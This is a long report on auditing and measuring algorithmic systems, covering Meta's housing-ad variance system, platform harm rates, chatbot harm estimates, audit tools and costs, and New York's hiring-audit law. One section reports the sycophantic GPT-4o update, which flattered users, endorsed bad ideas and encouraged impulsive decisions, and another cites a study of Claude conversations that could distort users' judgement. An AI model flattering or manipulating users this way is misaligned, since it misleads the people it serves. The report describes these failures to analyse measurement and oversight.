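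The result also depends on the baseline. The settlement weights eligible users by how many ads of any type they have seen, but Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the first report by the outside reviewer, describes the weights as counting only housing ads. If Meta had been showing one group too few housing ads, a baseline of only housing ads would treat that disparity as normal, a problem the settlement's baseline avoids.

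Once enough people have seen a housing ad, VRS measures the ad's variance and keeps measuring it for the rest of the campaign. It then raises or lowers the ad's bid for particular users, which changes the ad's chance of winning the auction. Meta describes this as offline reinforcement learning, meaning the software learned from past data which adjustments reduce variance. According to Imana and colleagues, VRS doesn't receive any individual's race or gender, only a numerical summary of the potential viewer and the latest variance measurement.

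### Estimating race without recording it

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles, but it doesn't store their race. It estimates race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and places:

P(race | surname, ZIP code) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(ZIP code | race)

Suppose 60% of people with a user's surname are white and 40% are Black, and Black Americans are twice as likely as white Americans to live in the user's ZIP code. The weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for Black, so the user has a 0.8 / (0.6 + 0.8) ≈ 57% chance of being Black. Meta assigns a user to a group if the probability exceeds 50%, so it would count this user as Black. If the threshold were 60%, Meta would label the user's race "unknown" and leave the user's impressions out of its calculation of racial variance.

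Guidehouse tested how much this threshold matters. It couldn't get data on individual users, so it invented about 10,000 people with realistic surnames and ZIP codes and assigned them random ad impressions. At the 50% threshold, 96.0% of the invented ads had a racial variance of 10% or less. At 60%, only 59.5% did. The small dataset may exaggerate the effect, because a stricter threshold drops more people, which leaves fewer impressions per ad and more variation by chance. Guidehouse accepted 50% because thresholds of 50% to 60% are common in finance. Meta told Guidehouse that the 50% threshold was in place when it and the government agreed on the targets, so a stricter threshold might have come with easier targets.

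BISG will also put some people in the wrong group, such as a Black user who lives in a mostly white neighbourhood and has a surname held mostly by white people. Random errors of this kind make a real gap look smaller, as in the hiring example with misclassified applicants.

Meta then adds random noise to the totals for each racial group, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them. The noise makes the measured variance of a single ad unreliable. Guidehouse had Meta process the invented data 30 times, and one ad's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% although its impressions never changed. The share of ads with a variance of 5% or less was much steadier, between 30.1% and 35.0%. An auditor can therefore use the noisy figures to judge the whole system, but not one landlord's ad.

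The noise usually makes Meta's results look worse. If an ad's audience matches the eligible audience perfectly, any noise increases the measured variance. Adding noise reduced the share of invented ads within the 5% threshold from 54.2% to an average of 32.9%. The October 2024 edition of Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* identifies two exceptions. Noise could help Meta pass when many ads are just above a threshold, or when many ads have few impressions, because Meta replaces negative counts with zero. Guidehouse concluded that neither exception changed its verdict.

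### Targets and the outside reviewer

The settlement left the two sides to agree on targets later. If they had failed to agree, it would have lapsed at the end of 2022, and the government could have gone back to court. In January 2023 they agreed on targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is within a threshold. The targets rose twice during 2023 and then stayed the same.

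Every four months, Meta had to report its coverage to the Justice Department and to Guidehouse, a consulting firm. This table shows the results for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, with the targets in parentheses.

| Period | Sex, within 10% | Sex, within 5% | Race, within 10% | Race, within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Apr 2023 | 89.7% (82.6%) | 81.6% (73.2%) | 77.2% (72.2%) | 56.7% (54.3%) |
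| Jan–Apr 2024 | 95.5% (91.7%) | 87.5% (84.5%) | 82.9% (81.0%) | 64.3% (61.0%) |
| May–Aug 2024 | 95.1% (91.7%) | 89.0% (84.5%) | 85.5% (81.0%) | 68.8% (61.0%) |

Meta met every target and improved substantially on race. In the last period, about one in seven of these ads still had a racial variance above 10%, and the targets allowed nearly one in five.

Guidehouse calculated coverage from Meta's data for each ad and got exactly the same figures as Meta. This is good evidence that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but weak evidence that the data were right. As Imana and colleagues point out, Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied, ran no test ads and had no direct access to Meta's internal data. The settlement let Guidehouse request anything necessary to verify compliance, and disputes over these requests could go to court, so its access, though far from complete, was better than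 most auditors get.

The checks found faults. While investigating the results of a test on invented data, Meta discovered that its software had sometimes sampled too few users to estimate the eligible audience, and it fixed this in January 2024. The June 2024 edition of Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) also reports that the calculation had omitted some housing ads that advertisers had also labelled as credit or employment ads. Guidehouse added them back and found that Meta still met the targets. The smallest margin at the time was 1.3 percentage points, so a somewhat larger error could have changed that finding.

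Meta proposed the reviewer and paid its fees, though the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. If Meta had missed the targets once, it would only have had to explain the cause and how it would fix it. After two failures in a row, either side could start a dispute procedure that might end with a judge imposing a remedy. The civil penalty for the original allegations was $115,054, which was the legal maximum but a trivial sum for Meta, so the threat of further court action was probably more important.

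### Testing the system from outside

Imana and colleagues tested VRS without Meta's help by buying ads. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which turns VRS on, and once without the label. Running a real housing ad without the label breaks Meta's rules, so they used ads for other things, such as a hair product, golf and university courses. They built the audiences from North Carolina voter records, which list race, and arranged them so that they could tell from a viewer's location whether the viewer was Black or white.

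They ran 36 pairs of ads, 18 to measure race and 18 to measure gender. Without VRS, racial variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With VRS, it was below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. Gender variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without VRS.

The experiment is partly circular, however. Only Meta knows the true eligible shares, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the results of the ads with VRS, which made those ads likely to be close to the estimate. The results show convincingly that VRS pulls different ads towards a similar audience, but they can't show that it is the audience the settlement requires.

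Meta also chose to extend VRS to employment and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets. The researchers tested this with the hair product ad, which tends to go to Black women:

| Label on the ad | Share of impressions to Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

Variance stayed above 10% with the employment and credit labels. The comparison used only one ad, shown to three audiences, but the large difference suggests that the binding targets had more effect than the technology alone.

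### What the targets left out

VRS also had drawbacks that the targets didn't cover. In the experiment by Imana and colleagues, it reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. In four of six comparisons with the hair product ad, both groups saw less of the ad. This effect, called levelling down, can satisfy a variance target without giving anyone a better chance of finding a home.

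Because Meta's variance measure counts impressions instead of people, it can also miss differences in how many men and women see an ad. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, its gender variance is zero when men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience. Imana and colleagues recommend that Meta count the people reached in each group instead.

The targets also gave every ad equal weight, so Meta could have met them while leaving the largest campaigns uncorrected. In a sample of political ads, which Imana and colleagues assumed were similar in size to housing ads, leaving out the largest 19% would have exempted 79% of impressions. They didn't show that Meta did this. In Guidehouse's reports, coverage was slightly higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for all ads with at least 300. This is mildly reassuring, although an ad with 1,000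 impressions is still small.

Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that VRS covers only race and gender, and treats them separately. The lawsuit had also alleged discrimination based on religion, disability, national origin and family status. An ad could therefore meet both targets while rarely reaching Black women, or disabled people of any race.

### Why measurement was possible, and what happened when the term ended

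The civil rights lawyer Peter Romer-Friedman told ProPublica that eliminating algorithmic bias had "never been a question of feasibility" but one of will. The VRS results partly support this, since Meta could measure and reduce a racial disparity across a huge number of ads once a lawsuit gave it a reason to. But the task was feasible partly because the two sides had agreed on a narrow quantity that Meta could calculate from its existing logs. A target for how many Black families found a home through the ads would have been closer to the law's purpose, but Meta doesn't have the data to calculate that number.

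The arrangement combined continuous monitoring by Meta with a periodic audit by Guidehouse. The US Department of Justice's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five audit reports, the latest covering May to August 2024. The settlement's term ended 22 months after that period, on June 27, 2026.

The court's order applied only during the term, so the settlement no longer requires Meta to run VRS, meet the targets or pay a reviewer. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta's ads, but it doesn't specify a variance threshold. Outsiders could repeat the paired test to find out whether the label still changes who sees an ad. At $20 per ad, the 36 pairs cost at most $1,440 in advertising.

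### Harmful views on large platforms

Social media companies also measure how much harmful content their users see. In April 2021, YouTube began publishing its violative view rate, the percentage of views that are of videos that break its rules. The company takes a random sample of views, and human reviewers decide whether each video breaks the rules. It estimated the rate at 0.16% to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020, more than 70% lower than three years earlier.

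This is a better measure of users' exposure than the number of videos a platform removes, because removals can rise when moderation improves or when people upload more harmful videos. A random sample also includes videos that YouTube's automatic classifiers missed, as long as the reviewers recognise the violation. Measuring rare harms this way requires a large sample. If YouTube's range were a 95% interval from a simple random sample, reviewers would have to check about 650,000 views. Facebook, which publishes similar figures, reduces the work for some harms by sampling more heavily where violations are likely and then correcting for the oversampling.

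The rate depends on rules that YouTube itself writes. If the company stops prohibiting a type of video, the rate falls even though people see the same content. Adding a rule can raise the rate, and YouTube warned in 2021 that it might rise for a while after such a change. To compare years fairly, reviewers would have to judge old and new samples by the same rules.

An average over all views can also hide a badly affected group. If a group of teenagers accounts for 1% of views and 10% of the videos they watch break YouTube's rules, they add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. Judging teenagers' exposure requires a separate rate for them, which YouTube's headline figure doesn't provide.

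Outside checks are possible but limited. Facebook's parent company hired the accounting firm EY to examine its content moderation figures for the last quarter of 2021, and EY concluded that they were fairly stated. Like Guidehouse, EY judged whether the company had calculated its metrics by the stated method, but EY did not judge whether Facebook's definition of hate speech was a good one.

### Measuring real conversations with chatbots

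Chatbot companies have more difficulty measuring harm, because it often depends on a whole private conversation. In October 2025, OpenAI published two estimates based on ChatGPT traffic.

The first concerned political bias. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model judge scored the answers for five kinds of bias, including presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and dismissing the user's view. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. OpenAI then applied the same method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias.

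That percentage is so low partly because most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics, as OpenAI acknowledged. For a voter, the relevant figure is the share of political responses that are biased. If 1% of all responses concern politics, then 0.01% of all responses is 1% of the political ones. OpenAI also defined bias, wrote the judge's instructions, and used one of its own models as the judge.

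For the second estimate, which concerned mental health, OpenAI worked with clinicians to describe signs of an emergency and then searched ChatGPT conversations for them. In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

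The percentages are much smaller for messages than for users, with about 0.01% of messages showing possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that level, a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000 would produce about as many false cases as there are real ones. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change the figures significantly. The figures also describe the users' condition, which ChatGPT may not have affected. To measure the system's behaviour, OpenAI had clinicians grade its replies, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

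Anthropic has published a method, called Clio, for studying conversations without staff reading them. A language model summarises each conversation without personal details. Clio then groups similar summaries, labels each group, and discards groups with too few users. Analysts see only the remaining groups. In June 2025 Anthropic used Clio on about 4.5 million conversations with Claude and found that 2.9% were mainly about emotional support, advice or companionship.

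Clio can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for, which a fixed metric can't do. But its privacy rule also removes the rarest topics, so analysts may never see a serious harm that affects ten people. If Anthropic can define a harm in advance, it can instead have a model score each conversation for it. A study from January 2026 used this method on 1.5 million conversations to find ones in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential for such distortion, though the rate was higher in conversations about subjects such as relationships.

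All these figures come from real use, which gives them a great advantage over benchmarks and an auditing agent's invented scenarios, but outsiders can hardly check them. Imana and colleagues could test Meta's claims by buying ads, but researchers cannot buy a random sample of other people's conversations with ChatGPT. An outside reviewer could take the sample inside the company and publish only the totals, much as Guidehouse did with ads. This would at least show whether a second set of judges gets a similar rate.

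### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them, endorsed bad ideas and encouraged anger or impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published that May. The update had done well on the company's standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test and trial results were good. None of the pre-release tests tracked sycophancy.

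OpenAI's written rules for its models already prohibited sycophancy, and researchers had tests for it, such as the sycophancy benchmark that Ren and colleagues compared with general capability in 2024. But OpenAI had not decided to make such a test part of its release process. It added one afterwards and said that it would treat problems of this kind as a reason to block a release, even when other measurements looked good.

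More frequent measurement with the existing metrics would not have helped, and might have made matters worse. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened the training that limited sycophancy. People often like flattery, so daily approval ratings could have risen while the model was getting worse. Anthropic's January 2026 study similarly found that Claude users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their judgement.

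## Surveys and cost accounts: which tools exist and what measurement costs

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic employ engineers who can build a measuring system from scratch. A hospital or a mid-sized employer would have to buy one or assemble it from existing tools. Several surveys have counted these tools, but published accounts of the cost of measurement are much rarer.

### Tools for continuous auditing

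Minkkinen and colleagues gave each of 35 tools and frameworks one point for every criterion it met:

1. It works in real time, or nearly so.
2. It repeats the audit regularly.
3. It collects and evaluates data.
4. It runs automatically.
5. It uses criteria set in advance.
6. It serves to meet a legal requirement.

Seven tools scored five or six points, which counted as high suitability for continuous auditing. Ten scored three or four, and 18 scored two or fewer. The table in the same paper has 38 rows, which divide into 8, 11 and 19, in similar proportions. Of those 38 tools, 25 use criteria set in advance, but only 8 repeat the audit regularly.

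The top group is of limited use for automated auditing because it contains only one tool that calculates fairness metrics, Microsoft's open-source software Fairlearn. Its other tool, capAI, is a procedure for checking compliance with the EU's AI Act and consists of a review protocol, a data sheet and a scorecard. The group also includes guidance from the British and Singaporean data protection authorities, which cannot be run automatically.

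The scoring was also lenient. Minkkinen and colleagues acknowledge that data collection, preset criteria and legal requirements are also part of ordinary audits. Australia's AI ethics framework got four points without meeting the real-time or repetition criteria.

Even Fairlearn's five points are debatable. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes Fairlearn and IBM's similar toolkit, AI Fairness 360, as evaluating a model at a single point in time. Both descriptions are defensible. Fairlearn calculates a gap whenever a program calls it, so an engineer can run it every night but has to supply the schedule, the data and the alarm.

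Amazon sells a tool that includes those parts, SageMaker Clarify. It recalculates bias metrics on each new window of live data, for example each week's decisions, and sends an alert if the confidence interval falls entirely outside an allowed range. This can miss a small but lasting problem. Suppose the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the true gap is 6, and each week's estimate has a margin of error of 3 points. A typical interval then runs from 3 to 9 points, which overlaps the allowed range, so most weeks produce no alert.

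*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* proposes an open alternative, CUSUM, which adds up the excess from week to week. In this example the total grows by about 1 point a week, so an alarm set at 8 points would go off after roughly two months. Like the betting test, CUSUM accumulates evidence that is too weak in any single week to raise an alarm.

### What the wider surveys found

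*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) maps 390 resources for auditing AI and reports interviews with 35 practitioners from 24 organisations. It sorts the tools by audit stage, and some appear in more than one.

| Stage | Tools |
|---|---|
| Discovering harms | 45 |
| Choosing and managing standards | 195 |
| Making systems transparent to auditors | 13 |
| Collecting data | 43 |
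| Analysing performance | 126 |
| Communicating results | 2 |
| Advocating for change | 14 |

Despite this supply, the practitioners often adapted tools or built their own. One reason may be that analysis is easier to package as a tool than data collection. A program that calculates an impact ratio works on any table of decisions, but getting the table means dealing with a particular company. The interviewees reported trouble obtaining good data that nobody had tampered with.

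Ojewale and colleagues did not test whether the 390 tools work, and they counted frameworks and white papers as tools along with software. Even a working tool can be unsuitable, since the World Privacy Forum found that many popular fairness tools have the US four-fifths rule built in, which doesn't suit other countries. The survey is also dated, because its search ended in September 2023, two years before Anthropic released Petri. Most of the interviews took place in North America, with people the researchers reached through professional contacts.

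For *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) searched computing papers, mostly from 2017 to 2023, for measures of 11 ethical principles and found 791 measures in 257 papers. Fairness accounts for 46% of the measures, and fairness, transparency, privacy and trust together account for about 90%, which leaves few for principles such as dignity, autonomy and responsibility.

Only 213 of the 791 measures (27%) came with an explicit criterion. This is the most inconvenient finding for a continuous audit, which needs criteria set in advance. Most of those criteria concerned fairness and required parity between groups, but few of the papers discussed how large a gap to tolerate.

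Some properties are also hard to measure automatically because measuring them requires asking people. All the measures of dignity, solidarity and autonomy in the collection concern how users interact with a system's output. One kind is a questionnaire about whether users felt dehumanised. A company could send it out every few months, but users would soon stop answering if it came every night.

Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as a model or a dataset, to a harm that users experienced. Companies may have unpublished evidence of this kind, but buyers will rarely find published evidence on whether a better score on a given metric means fewer people harmed.

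In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) studied completed audits and their effects, using 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and published material from journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms and consultancies. The effects of academic audits were often unclear, at least at the time of publication. Campaigners had more visible results. For instance, the legal non-profit Foxglove helped stop the British Home Office from using an algorithm that sorted visa applications. But campaigners choose their cases and publicise their victories, so the comparison doesn't show that their methods would work as well elsewhere.

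Birhane and colleagues could learn less about commercial audits than about any other kind they studied. One law firm markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential", and the consultancies publish little about their methods. Commercial audits are also the kind that companies would most likely buy to comply with a law.

### What new infrastructure would add

A continuous audit needs records that many programs don't keep. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) examined 85 GitHub projects that dealt with at least one principle of responsible AI. The developers of these projects were probably more interested in the subject than most.

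Of 5,733 calls to software libraries for responsible AI, only 2.1% concerned fairness, while 89% concerned privacy. Counting calls exaggerates the difference, because one project can call the same function hundreds of times. Fourteen projects used fairness functions and 26 used privacy functions.

Foalem and colleagues sampled 340 logging statements, the lines of code that write to a program's log, and found that 73% recorded no metric. Nearly all the others recorded training settings, accuracy or the model's weights, and the researchers identified none that recorded a fairness metric. One developer blamed a lack of commitment from management.

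The proposed list of things to log includes the impact ratio and the strength of privacy protection. Only 22 practitioners, 0.8% of those invited, answered the survey used to check the proposal. Logging the impact ratio every night would require few resources, but an auditor who doubts the ratio also needs the individual decisions and each applicant's demographic group to recalculate it.

Waltersdorfer, Ekaputra and colleagues (2024), in *AuditMAI*, offer a blueprint for collecting such records automatically. They developed it from two projects, one on software that extracts information from environmental permits and one on a platform for sharing health data. Those projects led to four requirements:

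- identifying which records matter at each stage of a system's life
- collecting them in whatever format each component produces
- automating their collection and storage
- letting people without technical training search them

On the health platform, for example, an auditor could ask whether the software checked users' consent when it collected data for a study. The auditor can answer that from the logs because the check either ran or didn't. None of the example questions from the two projects is about whether a system treats groups fairly, so AuditMAI would make an audit cheaper to run but wouldn't help much in choosing a metric. Waltersdorfer and colleagues had implemented only part of the blueprint and had not yet evaluated the whole.

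### Building a metric and running it again

Automation has very different effects on the cost of building a valid metric and the cost of each further run. Suppose a company wants to measure how often its chatbot demeans people, using 10,000 conversations per run. Staff time costs $60 an hour, and two people label each conversation for 50 cents each. These pay rates and the hours in the table are invented. A model judge could instead read 2,000 tokens and write 200 for each conversation. At the GPT-5.5 prices listed in *TraceBench* (2026), $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, this costs 1.6 cents per conversation.

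| | People label | Model judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the property and writing guidelines (200 hours) | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Labelling 2,000 test conversations by hand | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Comparing the judge with those labels (100 hours) | – | $6,000 |
| Cost of building the metric | $14,000 | $20,000 |
| Labelling 10,000 conversations | $10,000 | $160 |
| Checking 500 of them by hand | – | $500 |
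| Cost of each run | $10,000 | $660 |

If the company runs the metric only once, using the judge lowers the total cost from $24,000 to $20,660. Over a year of monthly runs, it lowers the total from $134,000 to about $28,000, including $20,000 to build the metric. The judge cuts the cost of each run by 93%, but the metric costs more to build because the company has to validate the judge as well as the definition.

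The company has to pay to build a new metric whenever it wants to measure something else. A metric for how often a system encourages self-harm needs its own definition, labels and validation, and adapting an existing metric to another language may require repeating much of that work.

Once a judge does most of the labelling, the remaining human labels make up most of the cost of each run. Switching to MiniMax M2.7, which *TraceBench* lists at $0.30 and $1.20 per million tokens, would cut the judge's share from $160 to about $8, but the run would still cost about $508. Measuring rare harms takes far more labels. By the earlier calculation, detecting a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 labelled conversations a month, which would cost about $23,500 here if people labelled a simple random sample.

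AI can also reduce some of the building cost. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI agent that audits the tasks in existing benchmarks for an average of about 60 cents each, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. At that price, almost anyone who uses a benchmark can afford to check it. But people still have to decide what the benchmark should measure, and the $12,000 in the example includes the cost of that work.

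### Queries and computing

Testing an AI agent costs more than judging a finished conversation, because the agent takes many steps on each task. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) has 555 tasks in simulated business software. One run cost an estimated $4.77 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $191 with Claude Opus 5, although their scores were close, at 81% and 83%. These cost estimates exclude the simulator and the judge. An auditor can choose a cheap judge but has to test whichever model the company uses.

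A fairness audit multiplies the cost because it repeats the same task for different groups. The study of start-up screening made 5,400 calls per model for a single pitch. If each call cost as much as an average task in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, the total would be about $46 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $1,860 with Claude Opus 5. Judging a short pitch takes far less work than completing a business task, so the study's real costs were probably much lower.

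Tests of agents also need repeated attempts at the same task, since an agent may succeed once and then fail. *CFAgentBench* (2026) runs 40 construction-finance tasks five times each. This costs $0.78 to $2.98 for open-weight models and an estimated $57 for Claude Opus 4.8. At $57, monthly runs cost about $700 a year and nightly runs about $21,000.

Running a larger benchmark even once can be expensive. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-engineering tasks, costs several hundred dollars with recent frontier models. *EarlyEval* reduces the cost by predicting the outcome of a task early, so the agent doesn't always have to finish it. That may suit a leaderboard, but an auditor would need evidence that the predictions are equally accurate for every group and that the agent's misconduct doesn't tend to occur near the end of a task.

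Falling token prices haven't necessarily made evaluation cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the overall cost of benchmarking had risen even as the price of a given level of performance fell. Running SWE-bench Verified cost about the same on average as before, but it cost thousands of dollars for some models. Some spending also produces no usable results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) had to exclude one agent's results after an automated search of the logs revealed a data leak.

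### Staff time at AstraZeneca

For many organisations, staff time will cost more than computing. The most detailed account is *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022). The researchers observed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and went through an audit in late 2021, sitting in on meetings and interviewing 18 people. For the audit, an outside firm checked whether the company followed its own ethics principles, mainly by interviewing staff and reading documents.

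The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, equivalent to three or four people working full time, and included no technical test of any AI model. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024), a companion paper, specifies that these were employees' hours and that the outside firm's fee was an additional cost.

The preparation took even more time than the audit. About four full-time staff coordinated AstraZeneca's AI governance during 2020 and 2021. If each worked 1,800 hours a year, the total was 14,400 hours, about seven times as many as the audit took. The company needed more than six months to write its principles and another year to spread them, and parts of the organisation still hadn't heard of them when the auditors arrived.

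Software could have saved only some of this time, because much of the work was reaching agreement. People disagreed, for instance, about what counted as AI. One manager objected that the department had no AI projects, just large-scale analytics with standard statistical techniques. AstraZeneca settled the matter with a list of examples. The rules don't cover a statistical test a researcher runs during data analysis, but they do cover an automated test that helps assign patients to groups in a clinical trial. AstraZeneca had no complete inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the company to pick the projects they examined in depth.

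AstraZeneca volunteered for both the audit and the study and, as Mökander and Floridi disclose, funded Mökander's doctoral studentship. A company with more to hide would be less likely to let researchers watch, and auditing it might take longer. Mökander and Floridi don't report the auditor's fee, and a confidentiality agreement kept them from naming the auditor. Other commercial audits are equally private, so there is little basis for estimating a typical fee.

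Mökander and Floridi cite a 2021 study for the European Commission, which estimated that certifying a system under the then-proposed AI Act would cost €16,800 to €23,000 on average. Other researchers supported the estimate, while critics called it too low. The study put this at 10% to 14% of development costs, which implies a system that cost only about €165,000 to develop, so the estimate is a poor guide for a large language model. At €50 an hour, AstraZeneca's 2,000 hours would have cost €100,000, but that audit covered a whole company's governance, not one system.

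Hardly any company would repeat such an audit every month. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing leading AI developers, sets the frequency of each check by how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance, safety culture and security in depth from time to time, while software would continuously monitor a model's behaviour and configuration. Galdón-Clavell recommends that the organisation using a system be responsible for its continuous evaluation, with independent audits continuing alongside. This division makes financial sense because the expensive human work is only occasional and software makes the frequent checks cheap.

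### Data and access as costs

Even free metrics need demographic data, but employers often don't record applicants' ethnicity or disability, and European data protection law prohibits organisations from processing such information unless an exception applies. Employers can ask applicants, but this is slow. If 40% answer a voluntary question, an employer needs 4,250 applicants to get the 1,700 usable records that the earlier example required for a 6-point gap. Those who answer may also differ from those who don't. Estimating group membership from names and addresses, as Meta does, avoids the wait but introduces errors.

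Measuring outcomes can cost even more. The hiring software in the earlier example rejected 1,460 people, of whom 198 were qualified. To measure equal opportunity, the employer would have to test some of those it rejected. If each test cost $50, finding one qualified person among them would cost about $370, because only about one in seven is qualified. The employer would have to pay this again for every new batch of applicants, and automating the calculation would not reduce the cost. A lender would have to make loans it would otherwise refuse, and would probably lose money on some.

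Birhane and colleagues observe that auditors who have no contract with the company they examine struggle to get information and risk retaliation. Auditors with a contract get more information, but the company often chooses and pays them. Birhane and colleagues call anyone with such a contract an "internal" auditor, which would include the outside firm at AstraZeneca.

However, a contract with the company doesn't give auditors access to its suppliers' records. Neither AstraZeneca nor its auditors could fully inspect the data behind software the company had bought. When asked about one system's training data, an employee replied, "We don't have access to that data," and referred the auditors to the supplier. Some suppliers may not have the information either. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that developers often regard documentation as optional and too time-consuming.

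Mökander and Floridi recommend adding ethical criteria to the purchasing process. They warn that a company that applies its rules only to systems it builds may outsource its sensitive projects. A buyer can ask for logs, documentation and notice of changes before signing a contract, when the supplier has much more reason to agree because it still wants the sale.

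## Records of audit laws in operation

New York City has required yearly audits of hiring software since July 2023. The first yearly audits of large online platforms under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) appeared at the end of 2024. Researchers have collected and read many of the published reports, and their work gives some idea of what happens when the law requires periodic audits.

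### What New York's audit measures

Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless it has had an independent audit within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The city's rule, archived in the legal archive AGORA as *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, sets out the calculations. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. The auditor must also state how many people the calculations leave out because their group is unknown. A program could do all this every night, but the rule sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 may keep using it after publishing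 the number, although other discrimination laws still apply.

If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may have little to do with whom the employer picks. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 200 top scorers, and 160 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

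The audit doesn't cover age or disability, and it can't detect an equal opportunity gap because it doesn't compare qualified applicants. Auditors may omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically defensible because ratios for such small groups are mostly noise, and the published summary must still give the group's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate.

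Auditors must normally use data from real use of the tool, and they may pool this data from several employers. If there isn't enough, they may use "test data", which the rules define only as data that isn't historical. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that auditors may exclude certain time periods if they disclose the exclusion. The rules also let auditors decide how to access the algorithm and interpret the evidence.

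An employer may rely on an audit result for one year. The rule doesn't require a new audit when the vendor updates the software, although a bias can change within weeks when a provider changes its model. The rule also limits the age of the audit but not of the data, so a recent audit may describe much older decisions.

The arithmetic is easy to automate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a tool that their firm, Eticas, built for this law. They also discuss problems that faster calculation doesn't solve, including data requirements, data reliability and which groups the audit covers.

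### Why a missing audit is hard to interpret

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with job openings in New York City at the time.

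This doesn't mean that 95% of these employers broke the law. An employer may have no audit because it doesn't use such a tool, hasn't heard of the law, or is still looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that is hard to find or that it decided not to publish. Because of this ambiguity, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance", an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

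The main source of uncertainty is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law covers a tool whose score counts for 40% of one employer's decision if a CV and an interview count for 30% each, but it probably exempts the same tool at the same weight if another employer gives an interview the remaining 60%.

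When Wright and colleagues contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. The replies also turned up two audits that the students had missed. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may be different for jobs such as warehouse or restaurant work.

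Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports, only nine were below the 0.8 benchmark. There is reason to doubt that the tools were that even-handed, though they may have been. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the benchmark. Several audit firms said they had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Another employer had taken down a report that contained two ratios below 0.8.

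Employers may be better off not publishing their audit results. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a published low ratio could help applicants or a federal agency bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Employers with the worst results therefore have the strongest reason to keep them private.

### What the published audits contain

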